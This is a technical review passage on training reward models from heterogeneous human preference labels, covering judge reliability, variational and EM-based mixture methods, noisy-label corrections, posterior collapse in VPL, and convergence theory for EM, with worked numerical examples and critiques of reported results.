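Even if the individual terms don't help at test time, they might also help during training by absorbing differences that would otherwise distort the shared direction. On one split of Community Alignment, RBD's shared direction scored 70.5%, while a single direction fitted by logistic regression scored 64.9%. A difference in regularisation could equally explain the gap. Fitting RBD with every δ fixed at zero from the start, under the same penalty on the shared reward, would distinguish between these explanations.

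### Alternating between rewards and reliability

Judges may also differ in how reliably they pick the better response. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one reward, and that a judge's background determines how closely their choices follow it. The probability of choosing A over B is

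σ(g · θ·(φ(A) − φ(B))).

Here θ·φ is the shared reward, with known features φ from a frozen model, and g is the judge's reliability. At g = 2, the judge picks the better response 88% of the time when the rewards differ by 1. At g = 0 the judge picks at random, and when g is negative the judge tends to pick the worse response. Reliability is a weighted sum of facts about the judge, such as age and familiarity with language models, with unknown weights γ. One of these weights is fixed at 1, because otherwise doubling γ and halving θ would leave every probability unchanged.

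They state in Lemma 1 that the loss is biconvex in θ and γ, for the same reason as in V and w. Each round of their algorithm takes one gradient step on θ, then one on γ using the new θ.

Biconvexity alone does not guarantee that these steps reach the right answer, so Liu, Lu and Sun add further conditions. The starting point must lie within some fixed distance of the true parameters. The facts about judges and the features of responses must vary enough, and errors in θ must have only a weak effect on the estimate of γ and vice versa. With small steps and enough labels, they prove that after T rounds on n labels

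(error in θ)² + (error in γ)² ≤ ρᵀb² + c·log(1/δ)/((1 − ρ)n)

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n. In ρᵀ, the T is a power. The number ρ is less than 1, b bounds the initial error and c is a constant. The first term is the remaining optimisation error, which shrinks by a constant factor each round. The second is the error due to limited data. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many labels, once the algorithm has run long enough.

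The theorem gives only a local guarantee for this non-convex problem. It assumes a starting point close to the true parameters but doesn't show how to find one, and a developer can't check the distance because the true parameters are unknown. Random starting points worked well in a simulation with five unknown parameters, but they may work less well in a model with thousands.

Liu, Lu and Sun also derive confidence intervals and apply the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. Reliability was 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.277 to 0.289. For people unsure whether they had directly used a language model, reliability was 0.079 lower than for their baseline group.

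These intervals are probably too narrow. The theory assumes that all comparisons are independent, but the 1,500 annotators contributed about 28 each, and an annotator's age is the same in all of them, so the evidence about age depends largely on the number of annotators, not the number of comparisons.

Judges can also receive low reliability estimates because their values differ, even if they are careful. Suppose most judges value accuracy, a minority values politeness, and the two qualities are unrelated in the data. The shared reward will mostly reflect accuracy, so the minority's choices will look random and the model will assign them a reliability near zero. Because g multiplies each label's effect on θ, training will then almost ignore the minority. Careless judges could produce the same labels, and a model that doesn't allow for differences in values will always attribute them to carelessness.

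### Keeping uncertainty about the weights

Five labels give little information about a judge's weights, but LoRe and RBD still produce a single estimate of them. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, first infers a probability distribution over each judge's preferences.

A neural network turns each of the judge's labelled pairs into a normal distribution over points in a preference space. VRF then multiplies these distributions, which gives more influence to the more precise ones and makes the result narrower with each added label. In one dimension, for example, a distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.25 and another with mean 0 and variance 1 combine into one with mean 0.8 and variance 0.2.

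Each shared feature also has a normal distribution in this space. The closer a judge's distribution is to a feature's, in both position and spread, the larger the weight on that feature. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Computing them for a new judge requires only one pass through the network. This takes 0.6 milliseconds once the embeddings are ready, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights by gradient descent.

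VRF also changes the Bradley–Terry loss. It takes the features' score gaps for a pair, computes their mean m and variance v under the judge's weights, and predicts the choice with probability

σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)).

If a judge puts equal weight on two features whose gaps are 3 and −1, the mean gap is 1 and the variance is 4. The prediction is then 65%, compared with 73% under the ordinary formula. If all the weight is on one feature with a gap of 1, the variance is zero and the prediction is 73% under both formulas.

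This variance measures how much the features disagree, not how uncertain the weights are. The prediction is the same 65% whether a judge is known to care equally about both features or the weights are a guess. Uncertainty from having few labels affects the prediction only by changing the weights. VRF's training objective also differs from the ELBO, although it includes a KL term that keeps each judge's distribution close to those of the features. The ELBO would average the log-likelihood over possible preferences, whereas VRF reduces the distribution to one set of weights before scoring.

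Lee, Kweon and colleagues tested VRF with a 0.6-billion-parameter backbone trained along with the features. The judges are simulated in PersonalLLM and real in TL;DR (comparisons of summaries) and PRISM. The figures are averages of the accuracy for judges seen in training and the accuracy for new judges.

| Model | PersonalLLM, most diverse judges | TL;DR, 150 pairs per judge | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
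| Single Bradley–Terry model | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

The gain is large for simulated judges, who are designed to differ, but only about 2 points for real people. Even that gain may not come from individual preferences. VRF differs from the Bradley–Terry model in its loss and features as well as its weights, and replacing its loss with the ordinary one lowered its PRISM accuracy to 58.2%. Giving every judge in VRF the same average weights, as Eldagla and colleagues did with RBD, would show how much of the gain comes from individual preferences.

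VRF's accuracy also depended on its prior, which places judges near the shared features. Replacing it with a standard normal distribution reduced accuracy by 3.6 points on PersonalLLM and 1.6 on PRISM. An earlier variational method, VPL, instead infers each judge's preferences separately, which Lee, Kweon and colleagues say leads to posterior collapse when labels are scarce. VPL scored 59.2% on PRISM, below the single Bradley–Terry model.

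VRF's probabilities were usually better calibrated than those of the Bradley–Terry model. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. But on TL;DR with 150 pairs per judge, the gap rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2 points. VRF's average loss per label there was 0.720, worse than the 0.693 it would have got by predicting 50% for every pair, so VRF often picked the right summary but was far too confident when it was wrong.

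## Sorting judgements by hidden group, criterion or error

VRF places every judge at a slightly different point in a preference space. A coarser model assumes that judges fall into a few groups, each with its own reward model, so the only hidden variable for each judge is their group. The hidden variable can also be whether a label is correct. Because it has so few possible values in either case, EM can compute its posterior exactly.

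### EM for a mixture of reward models

Suppose there are K groups and group k contains a share w_k of the judges. Write d_ik for the score gap by which reward model k favours the response that a judge chose in comparison i. The gap is negative if the model favours the other response. The E-step computes the probability that judge j belongs to each group:

q_j(k) = w_k Π_i σ(d_ik) / Σ_l w_l Π_i σ(d_il).

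These probabilities are called responsibilities. The M-step sets each w_k to the average of q_j(k) over all judges. It also trains reward model k on all judges' labels, multiplying the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on judge j's labels by q_j(k).

Suppose a judge makes five choices. The first group's reward model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, whose product is 0.151. The second group's model gives them 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, whose product is 0.050. If the groups are equally large, the judge belongs to the first group with probability 0.75. Soft assignment then gives the five labels a weight of 0.75 in training the first model and 0.25 in training the second. Hard assignment uses them to train only the first model.

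The sizes of the groups matter too. If only 20% of judges belong to the first group, the probability falls to 0.43, and the second group becomes the better guess.

Soft and hard assignment converge as each judge supplies more labels. If one model makes each of a judge's choices twice as probable as the other does, the responsibility is 0.67 after one label and 0.97 after five. When a dataset doesn't record who gave each label, each responsibility has to be computed from a single label, so most stay far from 0 and 1. As the identifiability results showed, even unlimited labels without judge identities determine the groups only under strong assumptions.

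Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied this algorithm to language models, assigning each judge to exactly one group. They used GPT-4 to simulate 60 training users, 30 in each of two groups with different instructions about what to prefer, and fitted two reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had put every user in the right group.

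That test was easy because the users were simulated, the groups were equally large and the researchers knew how many there were. Their E-step also leaves out the group sizes w_k. This does no harm when the groups are equal, but with unequal groups it would assign too many judges whose group is unclear to a small group.

The problem of small groups motivated Chakraborty and colleagues' work. When they trained a single reward model on equal numbers of users from each group, it predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times larger, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

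To protect minorities, they train the language model on the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward. On one of their three datasets, the resulting model beat the untrained one in 57.8% of comparisons by one group's standard and 55.6% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward, learned from data split ten to one between the groups, won 56.0% and 45.0%. But the evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. The method also compares scores from separate reward models, whose zero points are arbitrary, so adding 5 to every score in one model could change which group counts as worst off.

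### When the groups are less distinct

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, ran the same EM algorithm on a population without clear groups. They built 200 simulated personas, each from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and used GPT-4o-mini to generate the probability that each persona would prefer one chatbot response to another. The dataset contained five labels from each sampled user. The aim was to recover the population's average reward. With two groups, EM did better than a single Bradley–Terry model, but its accuracy fell with three or five. They suggest that splitting the users left too little data per group, or that EM stopped at a poor stationary point.

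Groups may also be too similar to tell apart from a few choices. Two random personas' probabilities of choosing a given response differed by only 10 percentage points on average. Suppose one group chooses certain responses with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45. Even if all five of a user's choices point to the first group, its responsibility is only 0.73, which hard assignment treats as certainty.

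Their own method outperformed EM at every number of groups they tried, without knowing which labels came from the same user. It replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a smoothed count of the pairs on which the model's ranking disagrees with the label. The idea is that if people's departures from the average are symmetric, the majority choice on each pair matches the choice of the average reward. With 200,000 labels, this change cut the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41°, and the share of misranked pairs from about 12% to 8%.

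The symmetry assumption excludes cases like the earlier one, in which 69% of judges picked A but the average score favoured B. The method still worked when the personas did not satisfy the assumption exactly, so trying to identify groups may be wasted effort for a developer who wants only the average. However, the method can't identify what each judge wants.

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) applies soft assignment to single labels instead of judges. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more probable the language model makes it than a fixed reference model does. Mix-DPO trains several such models, or several output layers ("heads") on one shared model, and weights each model's or head's loss on a label by its responsibility for that label.

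They tested it by training GPT-2 to write film reviews, with preference pairs labelled according to sentiment, informativeness or grammar. Each of the three heads started with a responsibility of 1/3. By the end of training, their average responsibilities for the matching kinds of label were about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35.

Bohne and colleagues describe this as a clear separation, but EM had not sorted the labels by criterion. A head that had specialised in one criterion would have a responsibility near 1 for labels based on that criterion. The heads did produce different reviews, with one scoring 0.720 for sentiment and 0.213 for grammar and another scoring 0.632 and 0.267. A single label gives little evidence of which criterion it was based on. The result also depends on how the heads are initialised, since identical heads receive identical updates.

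The mixture as a whole scored higher than ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216) but lower on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). Most of the change remained with the group weights fixed at 1/3, so learning the weights contributed little.

Results were better when the prompt helped identify the category. In a second experiment, the prompts came from film or book reviews, and a small network used the prompt to predict each head's weight. The sentiment score for books rose from 0.648 with ordinary DPO to 0.709, and to 0.734 when the network was trained along with the heads. This approach, called MoE-DPO, suits criteria that depend on the task. It won't help if two judges apply different criteria to the same prompt, unless the network also receives information about the judge.

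### Hidden mistakes and a cap on their influence

Some labels contradict a reward model because the judge misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow for this by giving each label its own hidden shift δ. The probability of the recorded choice becomes σ(d + δ), where d is the score gap in favour of the chosen response. A large shift can explain a choice that the scores make improbable. Since most labels are presumably right, each shift carries a penalty, and the loss on a label is

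−log σ(d + δ) + λ|δ|,

with λ between 0 and 1.

The method, R³M, alternates between the shifts and the reward model. With the reward model fixed, the best shift has a closed form. A negative δ would raise both terms of the loss, so δ is never below zero. For a positive δ, the derivative of the loss is

−(1 − σ(d + δ)) + λ.

This is zero when σ(d + δ) = 1 − λ, which means that d + δ = log(1/λ − 1). If d is already larger than this value, any positive shift raises the loss, and the best choice is zero. Therefore

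δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − d, 0).

The reward model then takes an ordinary gradient step with the shift held fixed.

If λ = 0.3, then log(1/λ − 1) = 0.847. When the model scores the chosen response 2 points below the rejected one, δ = 0.847 + 2 = 2.847. The shift reduces the size of the gradient with respect to the gap from 1 − σ(−2) = 0.881 to 1 − σ(0.847) = 0.3. Every label with a gap below 0.847 gets the same gradient size, so the method effectively caps the gradient at λ.

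With the cap, the current gap determines the shifts, so they don't have to be stored. Substituting the best δ back into the loss makes it a straight line below the threshold and the usual logistic curve above it, so it is still convex in the gap. With linear scores, the whole problem remains convex.

At λ = 0.3, a label gets a positive shift whenever the model gives the recorded choice a probability below 70%. This includes many pairs on which the model and the judge agree, so a positive shift doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong. At λ = 0.5, a label gets a positive shift exactly when the model favours the other choice.

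Bukharin and colleagues applied the method to DPO with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using existing human labels. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the trained models' responses against the starting model's on 800 prompts per task. The win rate rose from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. Each gain is less than twice its standard error if the errors in the two win rates are independent, but both tasks improved by a similar amount. The method gave positive shifts to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude agreed with these labels less often than with the rest. In simulated robot control with deliberately corrupted labels, the method beat standard training in 26 of 27 settings.

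They also prove that a limited number of corrupted labels barely harms the learned rewards. However, the proof uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the loss above. The gradient of the ordinary loss never reaches 1, so every shift is zero and the method reduces to standard training with bounded rewards. The guarantee therefore applies equally to the standard method, and any evidence for the cap has to come from the experiments.

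### Inferring whether each label is right

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, treat the correctness of a label as a hidden variable with two values. Each judge has a reliability η, the probability that they record the better response. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p, the E-step computes the probability that the label is right:

c = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The M-step trains the model on both labels, with weight c on the recorded choice and 1 − c on the opposite one. It also sets each judge's reliability to the average c across that judge's labels. In practice, RE-PO takes one gradient step at a time and updates the reliabilities as a running average.

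With a reliability of 0.9 and a gap of −2, p is 0.119 and c is 0.549, so under the model the label is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The gradient's size is c − p = 0.430. The next table shows how strongly a label moves the gap towards the recorded choice under each method.

| Score gap for the recorded choice | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | R³M, λ = 0.3 | RE-PO, reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
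| 2 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.300 | 0.430 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.300 | 0.124 |
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.300 | 0.019 |

R³M limits the influence of a surprising label, whereas RE-PO eventually ignores it. While the judge's reliability is above 0.5, c is always greater than p, so RE-PO's push towards the recorded choice shrinks but never reverses. Cao and colleagues say that the loss on a noisy label ends up pushing the model towards the opposite choice, but that can't happen when reliability is above 0.5.

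Ignoring surprising labels helps when they are misclicks but does harm when the model is wrong. Suppose a reward model scores a fluent but misleading answer well above the one a careful judge picks. At a gap of −6, RE-PO gives the judge's correction about a fiftieth of its ordinary weight. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels. Their proof that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones assumes a perfectly calibrated model.

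The experiments started from models that already followed instructions well. RE-PO raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral 7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama 3 8B. The preference datasets in these experiments don't record which judge gave each label, so RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one judge. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points.

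The largest of these gains depends on tuning. In the Mistral experiment, every other initial reliability or averaging rate that Cao and colleagues tried gave results between 30.1% and 33.4%. These all beat ordinary DPO, but by 1.6 to 4.9 points instead of 7. Label smoothing, which assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong, did better than RE-PO in a few comparisons with other training objectives.

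Reliability is hard to separate from the strength of preference. *Users as Annotators* shows this with a model that has the same form as RE-PO's. Each user compares responses from a stronger language model and a weaker one, and picks the stronger model's response with probability

1/2 + a(μ − 1/2),

where μ is the rate at which fully attentive people pick it and a is the user's hidden attentiveness. (A reliability of η in RE-PO corresponds to an attentiveness of 2η − 1.) If μ is 0.6 and a is 1, the rate is 60%. If μ is 1 and a is 0.2, the rate is also 60%. No number of labels from this user can distinguish a careful judge of two similar models from a careless judge of two very different ones.

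*Users as Annotators* avoids the problem by having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. EM then estimates how attentiveness varies among users, without using the prompts or responses. Suppose μ is 0.7 and half of all users are fully attentive, while the others choose at random. A user who picks the stronger model's response 14 times out of 20 is attentive with probability 0.84. For a user who picks it 10 times, the probability is 0.15. The developer trains only on labels from users who seem attentive. This could remove a careful user who likes the weaker model's style, so the filter is safest when one model is better for nearly everyone.

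### Encoding a judge's past choices

A fixed number of groups can't represent people who differ by degrees. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the group with a code z, a short list of continuous numbers for each judge. In variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder takes several of a judge's labelled pairs and outputs a normal distribution q over the code. A decoder then takes a response and a code drawn from q and outputs a score.

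The two parts train together on a form of the ELBO. For one judge, it is

(average over q of Σ_i log σ(d_i(z))) − β KL(q ‖ N(0, I)),

where d_i(z) is the score gap for the judge's i-th choice, N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution and β is an adjustable weight. The formula is a true lower bound when β = 1. For a new judge, the encoder needs only a few labelled pairs and no further training.

The scale of the rewards can vary greatly between judges, making it harder to train a single policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues bounded the scores by having the model predict how each response would fare in pairwise comparisons. They report accuracy gains of 10–25% over earlier methods on language datasets that mix judges with conflicting preferences. The spread of q also measures uncertainty about the judge, so the system can choose the questions most likely to reduce that uncertainty.

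### Posterior collapse and the swap test

The decoder can also score fairly well while ignoring the code. The loss is then lowest when the encoder outputs the prior for everyone, which makes the KL term zero. This failure, called posterior collapse, turns VPL back into a single reward model. In March 2026, Kim and Kim reported it in VPL in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

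Reversing every choice in a judge's labelled pairs and running the encoder again shows whether the model has collapsed. In a healthy model, the mean of the code flips sign and its variance stays about the same. In a collapsed model, neither changes, so the encoder gives the same code to a judge and to one who made the opposite choice on every pair.

Kim and Kim ran the test on Pets, a dataset with one prompt and descriptions of four animals. Two kinds of simulated judge agree that the bird is best and the rabbit worst but disagree about dogs and cats. The code flipped as it should with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but stopped responding with an 8-billion-parameter one.

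They then used the harder UF-P datasets, in which simulated judges compare varied responses according to GPT-4's ratings. In UF-P-2, each judge uses the ratings for either helpfulness or honesty. UF-P-4 adds judges who use the ratings for instruction-following or truthfulness. On UF-P-4, VPL collapsed with both models at every β they tried.

Kim and Kim give two reasons for the collapse. The encoder has to compress long, ambiguous texts, so its codes are too noisy to help early in training. The decoder also sees the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict most choices without the codes. The KL penalty alone probably doesn't explain the collapse, since its weight β was only between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. On UF-P-2, VPL collapsed at the smallest of these values and recovered at a larger one.

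Their repair, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), has three parts:

- An extra loss requires the code's mean to reverse, and its variance to stay the same, when all the choices are reversed.
- A further network reshapes the normal distribution into a more flexible one. It uses the part of the encoder's output that changes sign under the swap to shift the code, and the part that doesn't to scale it.
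- The decoder adjusts how much the code affects the score, so that a clear preference counts for more than an uncertain one.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs at β = 3 × 10⁻⁶. A dimension of the code is active if its mean varies noticeably across the evaluation data.

| Method | Accuracy, Pets | Accuracy, UF-P-2 | Accuracy, UF-P-4 | Active dimensions, UF-P-2 | Active dimensions, UF-P-4 |
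|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry model | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% | – | – |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% | 91% | 0% |
| SPL | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% | 97% | 96% |

On UF-P-4, SPL scored about 5 points higher than VPL, and 4.5 points higher with the 3-billion-parameter model. These differences are far larger than the variation between runs, and SPL needed less than 2% more computing time. On UF-P-2, SPL scored only about 1 point higher.

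The accuracy figures are better evidence that the repair works than the active dimensions are. SPL's extra loss penalises any code that doesn't change when the choices are reversed, so it would be surprising if the dimensions stayed inactive. Active dimensions also don't guarantee better predictions. On UF-P-2, VPL was no more accurate than a single reward model, even though 91% of its dimensions were active. The swap test has the same limitation, because it checks the encoder and not whether the decoder uses the code. Kim and Kim checked the decoder by replacing the judge's code with random noise, which made almost no difference to VPL's predictions.

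The mirror rule also relies on judges who don't exist. In Pets, all the simulated judges like birds best and rabbits least, but a reversed judge would have the opposite preference. Some of the code therefore has to represent reversals of preferences that everyone shares. This did no visible harm in these tests, but the tests included only a few types of judge, each following one criterion consistently.

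"Posterior collapse" sometimes refers to a different failure. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports "VPL posterior collapse" in two simulated control tasks, where the encoder began to output undefined numbers. This numerical failure stops training, so it is much easier to notice than a model that trains normally while ignoring its code.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) added the swap-guided loss to a VPL-type model of real people's survey answers. The encoder received about 130 answers from each test respondent to the World Values Survey in the US and UK, and the model predicted held-out answers. Accuracy was 8.7 points higher with the respondent's own code than with another respondent's, which shows that the decoder was using personal information. The same difference was 6.6 points for PAL, which places each person among a few learned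 prototypes. On PrimeX, a smaller survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, the personal code made little difference for any method.

Differences in the data may explain the contrast with Eldagla and colleagues' null result on chatbot preferences. Answers about religion or politics reflect stable differences between people, and one answer often predicts another, while a choice between two chatbot responses may depend mostly on which response is better. The contribution of the swap-guided loss is also unclear, because VISTA refines each code with 100 further gradient steps on the respondent's own answers.

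## What can be proved when the reward model is a neural network

Almost all the reward models described so far are neural networks, so their training losses aren't convex. Several of the papers still include a theorem about training, but the theorems guarantee quite different things. It helps to keep four questions apart:

1. Would unlimited data determine the true parameters? (identifiability)
2. With a limited number of labels, is the best-fitting model close to the truth? (statistical accuracy)
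3. Does the training algorithm find the best-fitting model? (global optimisation)
4. Does the algorithm at least approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero? (stationarity)

How accurate the best-fitting network is and whether an algorithm can find it are largely independent questions. A theorem about accuracy doesn't give a way to find the best fit, and an algorithm can reach a stationary point that is a poor local optimum or a saddle point.

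### Linear scores

All four questions have good answers when the score is a weighted sum of known, sufficiently varied features and the true reward has the same form. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, proved the accuracy and optimisation results separately, which makes it easy to see the assumptions each one requires. They first assumed that the training problems are solved exactly. The loss of true reward caused by errors in the reward model then shrinks as √(d/n), for d features and n labels, so 100 times as many labels cut it to a tenth.

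The next result replaces the oracle with gradient descent. After t steps, the squared distance from the best-fitting weights, in the directions the data cover, is at most a constant times (1 − 1/n)^t, where n is the number of labels. With 10,000 labels, halving this bound takes about 6,900 steps. The bound goes to zero from any starting point, but it is probably loose, since the curvature of an average loss doesn't have to fall as labels accumulate.

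The proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the excess loss (the loss minus its minimum). Under this condition, a small gradient guarantees a nearly minimal loss, so an algorithm that reaches a stationary point has found the best fit. Without it, a stationary point may not be the best fit.

If even the best weighted sum of the features can differ from the true reward by ε, the error bound for a linear score gains a term of 2ε that more labels can't remove. This is the main reason to learn the features as well as the weights.

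### A saddle when features and weights are both unknown

Learning a single feature along with its weight is enough to lose the guarantee of global optimisation. Suppose a judge picks the more accurate of two responses 75% of the time. Let the model's score gap be uv, where u is the strength of a learned accuracy feature and v is the judge's weight on it. The average loss per label is

−0.75 log σ(uv) − 0.25 log σ(−uv).

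The loss reaches its minimum of 0.562 when σ(uv) = 0.75, or equivalently when uv = log 3 ≈ 1.099. At u = v = 0, the model predicts 50% and the loss is 0.693.

The derivative with respect to u is v(σ(uv) − 0.75), and the derivative with respect to v is u(σ(uv) − 0.75). Both are zero at the origin, where the loss is well above its minimum, so the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition fails. The origin is a saddle. The loss falls to 0.638 at u = v = 0.5 but rises to 0.763 at u = 0.5, v = −0.5.

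Alternating updates that start at the origin stay there. While u is zero, the score gap is zero whatever v is, so changing v can't lower the loss. The same holds for u while v is zero. A solver that broke the tie by choosing a random v would leave the origin. If u starts at a nonzero value, one full update of v sets it to 1.099/u and reaches the minimum.

This example has no bad local minimum, because the gradient is zero only at the origin or where σ(uv) = 0.75. Gradient descent with small steps ends at the saddle at the origin only if it starts exactly on the line u = −v, which a random start almost never does. But it can stay near the saddle for many steps. With a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at u = v = 0.001 takes about 190 steps to reach u = v = 0.1, and the loss falls by only 0.0025 over those steps, which a developer could easily mistake for convergence.

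With a neural network, the optimisation guarantee is local at best, as in the earlier theorem for rewards and judge reliability, which assumes that optimisation starts near the true values. The individual factors are also no longer identifiable, since u = 2 and v = 0.55 have the same product as u = 1 and v = 1.10 and fit the data equally well.

### Components that start identical

A mixture can get stuck in a similar way, even if each component's score is linear. If its two reward models start out identical, each label has the same probability under both models, so the E-step sets each model's responsibility for every label to that model's mixing weight. The M-step then trains each model on all the labels with a constant weight, which doesn't change the best fit. Both models therefore become the single Bradley–Terry model that best fits all the labels, and further rounds leave them unchanged.

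For example, suppose half the judges pick the more accurate response 90% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. Each judge labels two pairs of responses, and the group weights stay fixed at one half. If both components start with a rate of 60%, the first round moves both to the overall average of 55%, and they stay there. The log-likelihood is then −1.376 per judge, compared with −1.249 for the true groups.

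A small initial difference is enough for EM to separate the components. If they start at 0.56 and 0.54, the difference grows by about half in each of the early rounds, and they eventually reach 0.9 and 0.2. With five labels per judge, the difference roughly triples each round. With one label per judge, EM leaves 0.56 and 0.54 unchanged, because single labels identify only the average. Mix-DPO computes each responsibility from a single label, which may partly explain why its three heads' average responsibilities stayed so close to 1/3.

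### Where EM can stop

Wu (1983), in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm*, gave conditions under which every limit point of an EM run, meaning a value the run keeps returning close to, is a stationary point of the likelihood. These conditions hold if the parameters stay within a closed, bounded region and the observed and hidden data together follow a curved exponential family, a broad class of smooth probability models. Wu also proved that EM converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate if the likelihood has a single peak and satisfies a differentiability condition.

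The likelihood of a mixture with distinct components always has more than one peak, because swapping the components gives another peak of the same height. That duplicate is harmless, but there may also be lower peaks. In *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proved that lower peaks exist even with unlimited data from three or more equally large, well-separated Gaussian clusters of known spread. In their three-cluster example, two clusters are near each other and the third is far away. EM can converge to a solution with one fitted centre between the two nearby clusters and two at the distant one. The log-likelihood of such a solution can be arbitrarily lower than at the true centres.

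A mixture of reward models could presumably fail in the same way. Two of its three components would become nearly identical and split the majority between them, while the third would combine two minorities and fit neither well.

Jin and colleagues also showed that such failures can be typical. For every number of clusters M ≥ 3, there are mixtures on which EM, started from M random data points, ends at a bad solution with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM), where c is a constant. As a simplified illustration, if success required one starting point in each of M equally large clusters, its probability would be M!/M^M, which is 22% for three clusters, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten.

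The cause is local maxima rather than saddles, because they proved that a gradient version of EM with suitable steps almost never converges to a strict saddle, meaning a saddle with a direction of clear improvement. Two clusters seem much easier than three. In their plot for clusters centred at −4 and 4, the only stationary points are the two correct solutions and a saddle where both fitted centres are zero, which is the Gaussian counterpart of identical components. *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* studies EM from all starting points for specific two-cluster models.

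Starting EM close enough to the best fit can remove the difficulty. Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, gave conditions under which each step from such a start, with unlimited data, reduces the distance to the best-fitting parameters by a constant factor. With limited data, EM then gets within statistical error of the best fit in fairly few steps. They worked out the details for a mixture of two Gaussians, a mixture of two linear regressions, and linear regression with missing inputs.

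The result for mixtures of regressions doesn't apply to anonymous preference labels, although that setting most resembles a mixture of reward models. In that setting, half the data follow weights θ and half follow −θ. Each outcome is a number, so its size provides information about θ even when its sign is unpredictable. A preference label has only a sign, so if two equally large groups have exactly opposite preferences, every preference rate is 50% whatever θ is.

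### Why approximate EM can lower the likelihood

Write ℓ for the log-likelihood. Exact EM never lowers it, because the E-step closes the gap between the ELBO and ℓ at the old parameters and the M-step then raises the ELBO:

ℓ(old) = ELBO(q, old) ≤ ELBO(q, new) ≤ ℓ(new).

The argument doesn't require the M-step to find the maximum. Any new parameters that don't lower the ELBO will do.

The first equality fails if q is not the posterior. If q's KL divergence from the posterior at the old parameters is g, then ELBO(q, old) is ℓ(old) − g. The conclusion weakens to ℓ(new) ≥ ℓ(old) − g, so the log-likelihood can fall by as much as g.

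A round of hard assignment can raise the ELBO while making the model fit the data worse, as happens with the judge who attends to correctness or style. With 80 choices of A and 20 of B, the best weight on correctness is 0.857 and the log-likelihood is −50.04. One round of hard assignment from there moves the weight to 0.80, which raises the ELBO from −64.14 to −62.93 but lowers the log-likelihood to −50.50.

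Other restrictions on q have the same effect. If both steps raise the same ELBO, the bound never falls, but the likelihood may fall. LatentRM fixes q to the prior, so its training raises the bound. In VPL a network produces q, and the developer usually can't compute the gap between the bound and the likelihood because the exact posterior is unknown.

Sampling in the E-step adds noise. Suppose the E-step draws one hidden value per judgement from the exact posterior and the M-step treats the draws as observed. In the same example, the new weight typically differs from 0.857 by about 0.03, which lowers the likelihood because 0.857 was the best weight.

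Sampled versions of EM therefore need their own theorems. *On Convergence Properties of the Monte Carlo EM Algorithm* (2012) reviews results for a version that replaces the exact average over hidden values with an average over simulated ones. *Convergence of a Stochastic Approximation Version of the EM Algorithm* (Delyon, Lavielle and Moulines, 1999) covers a version that keeps a running average across rounds and gives new simulations less and less influence, so that the noise averages out. Methods that draw one rationale per pair and run a few rounds neither average over several simulated rationales nor keep a running average across rounds.

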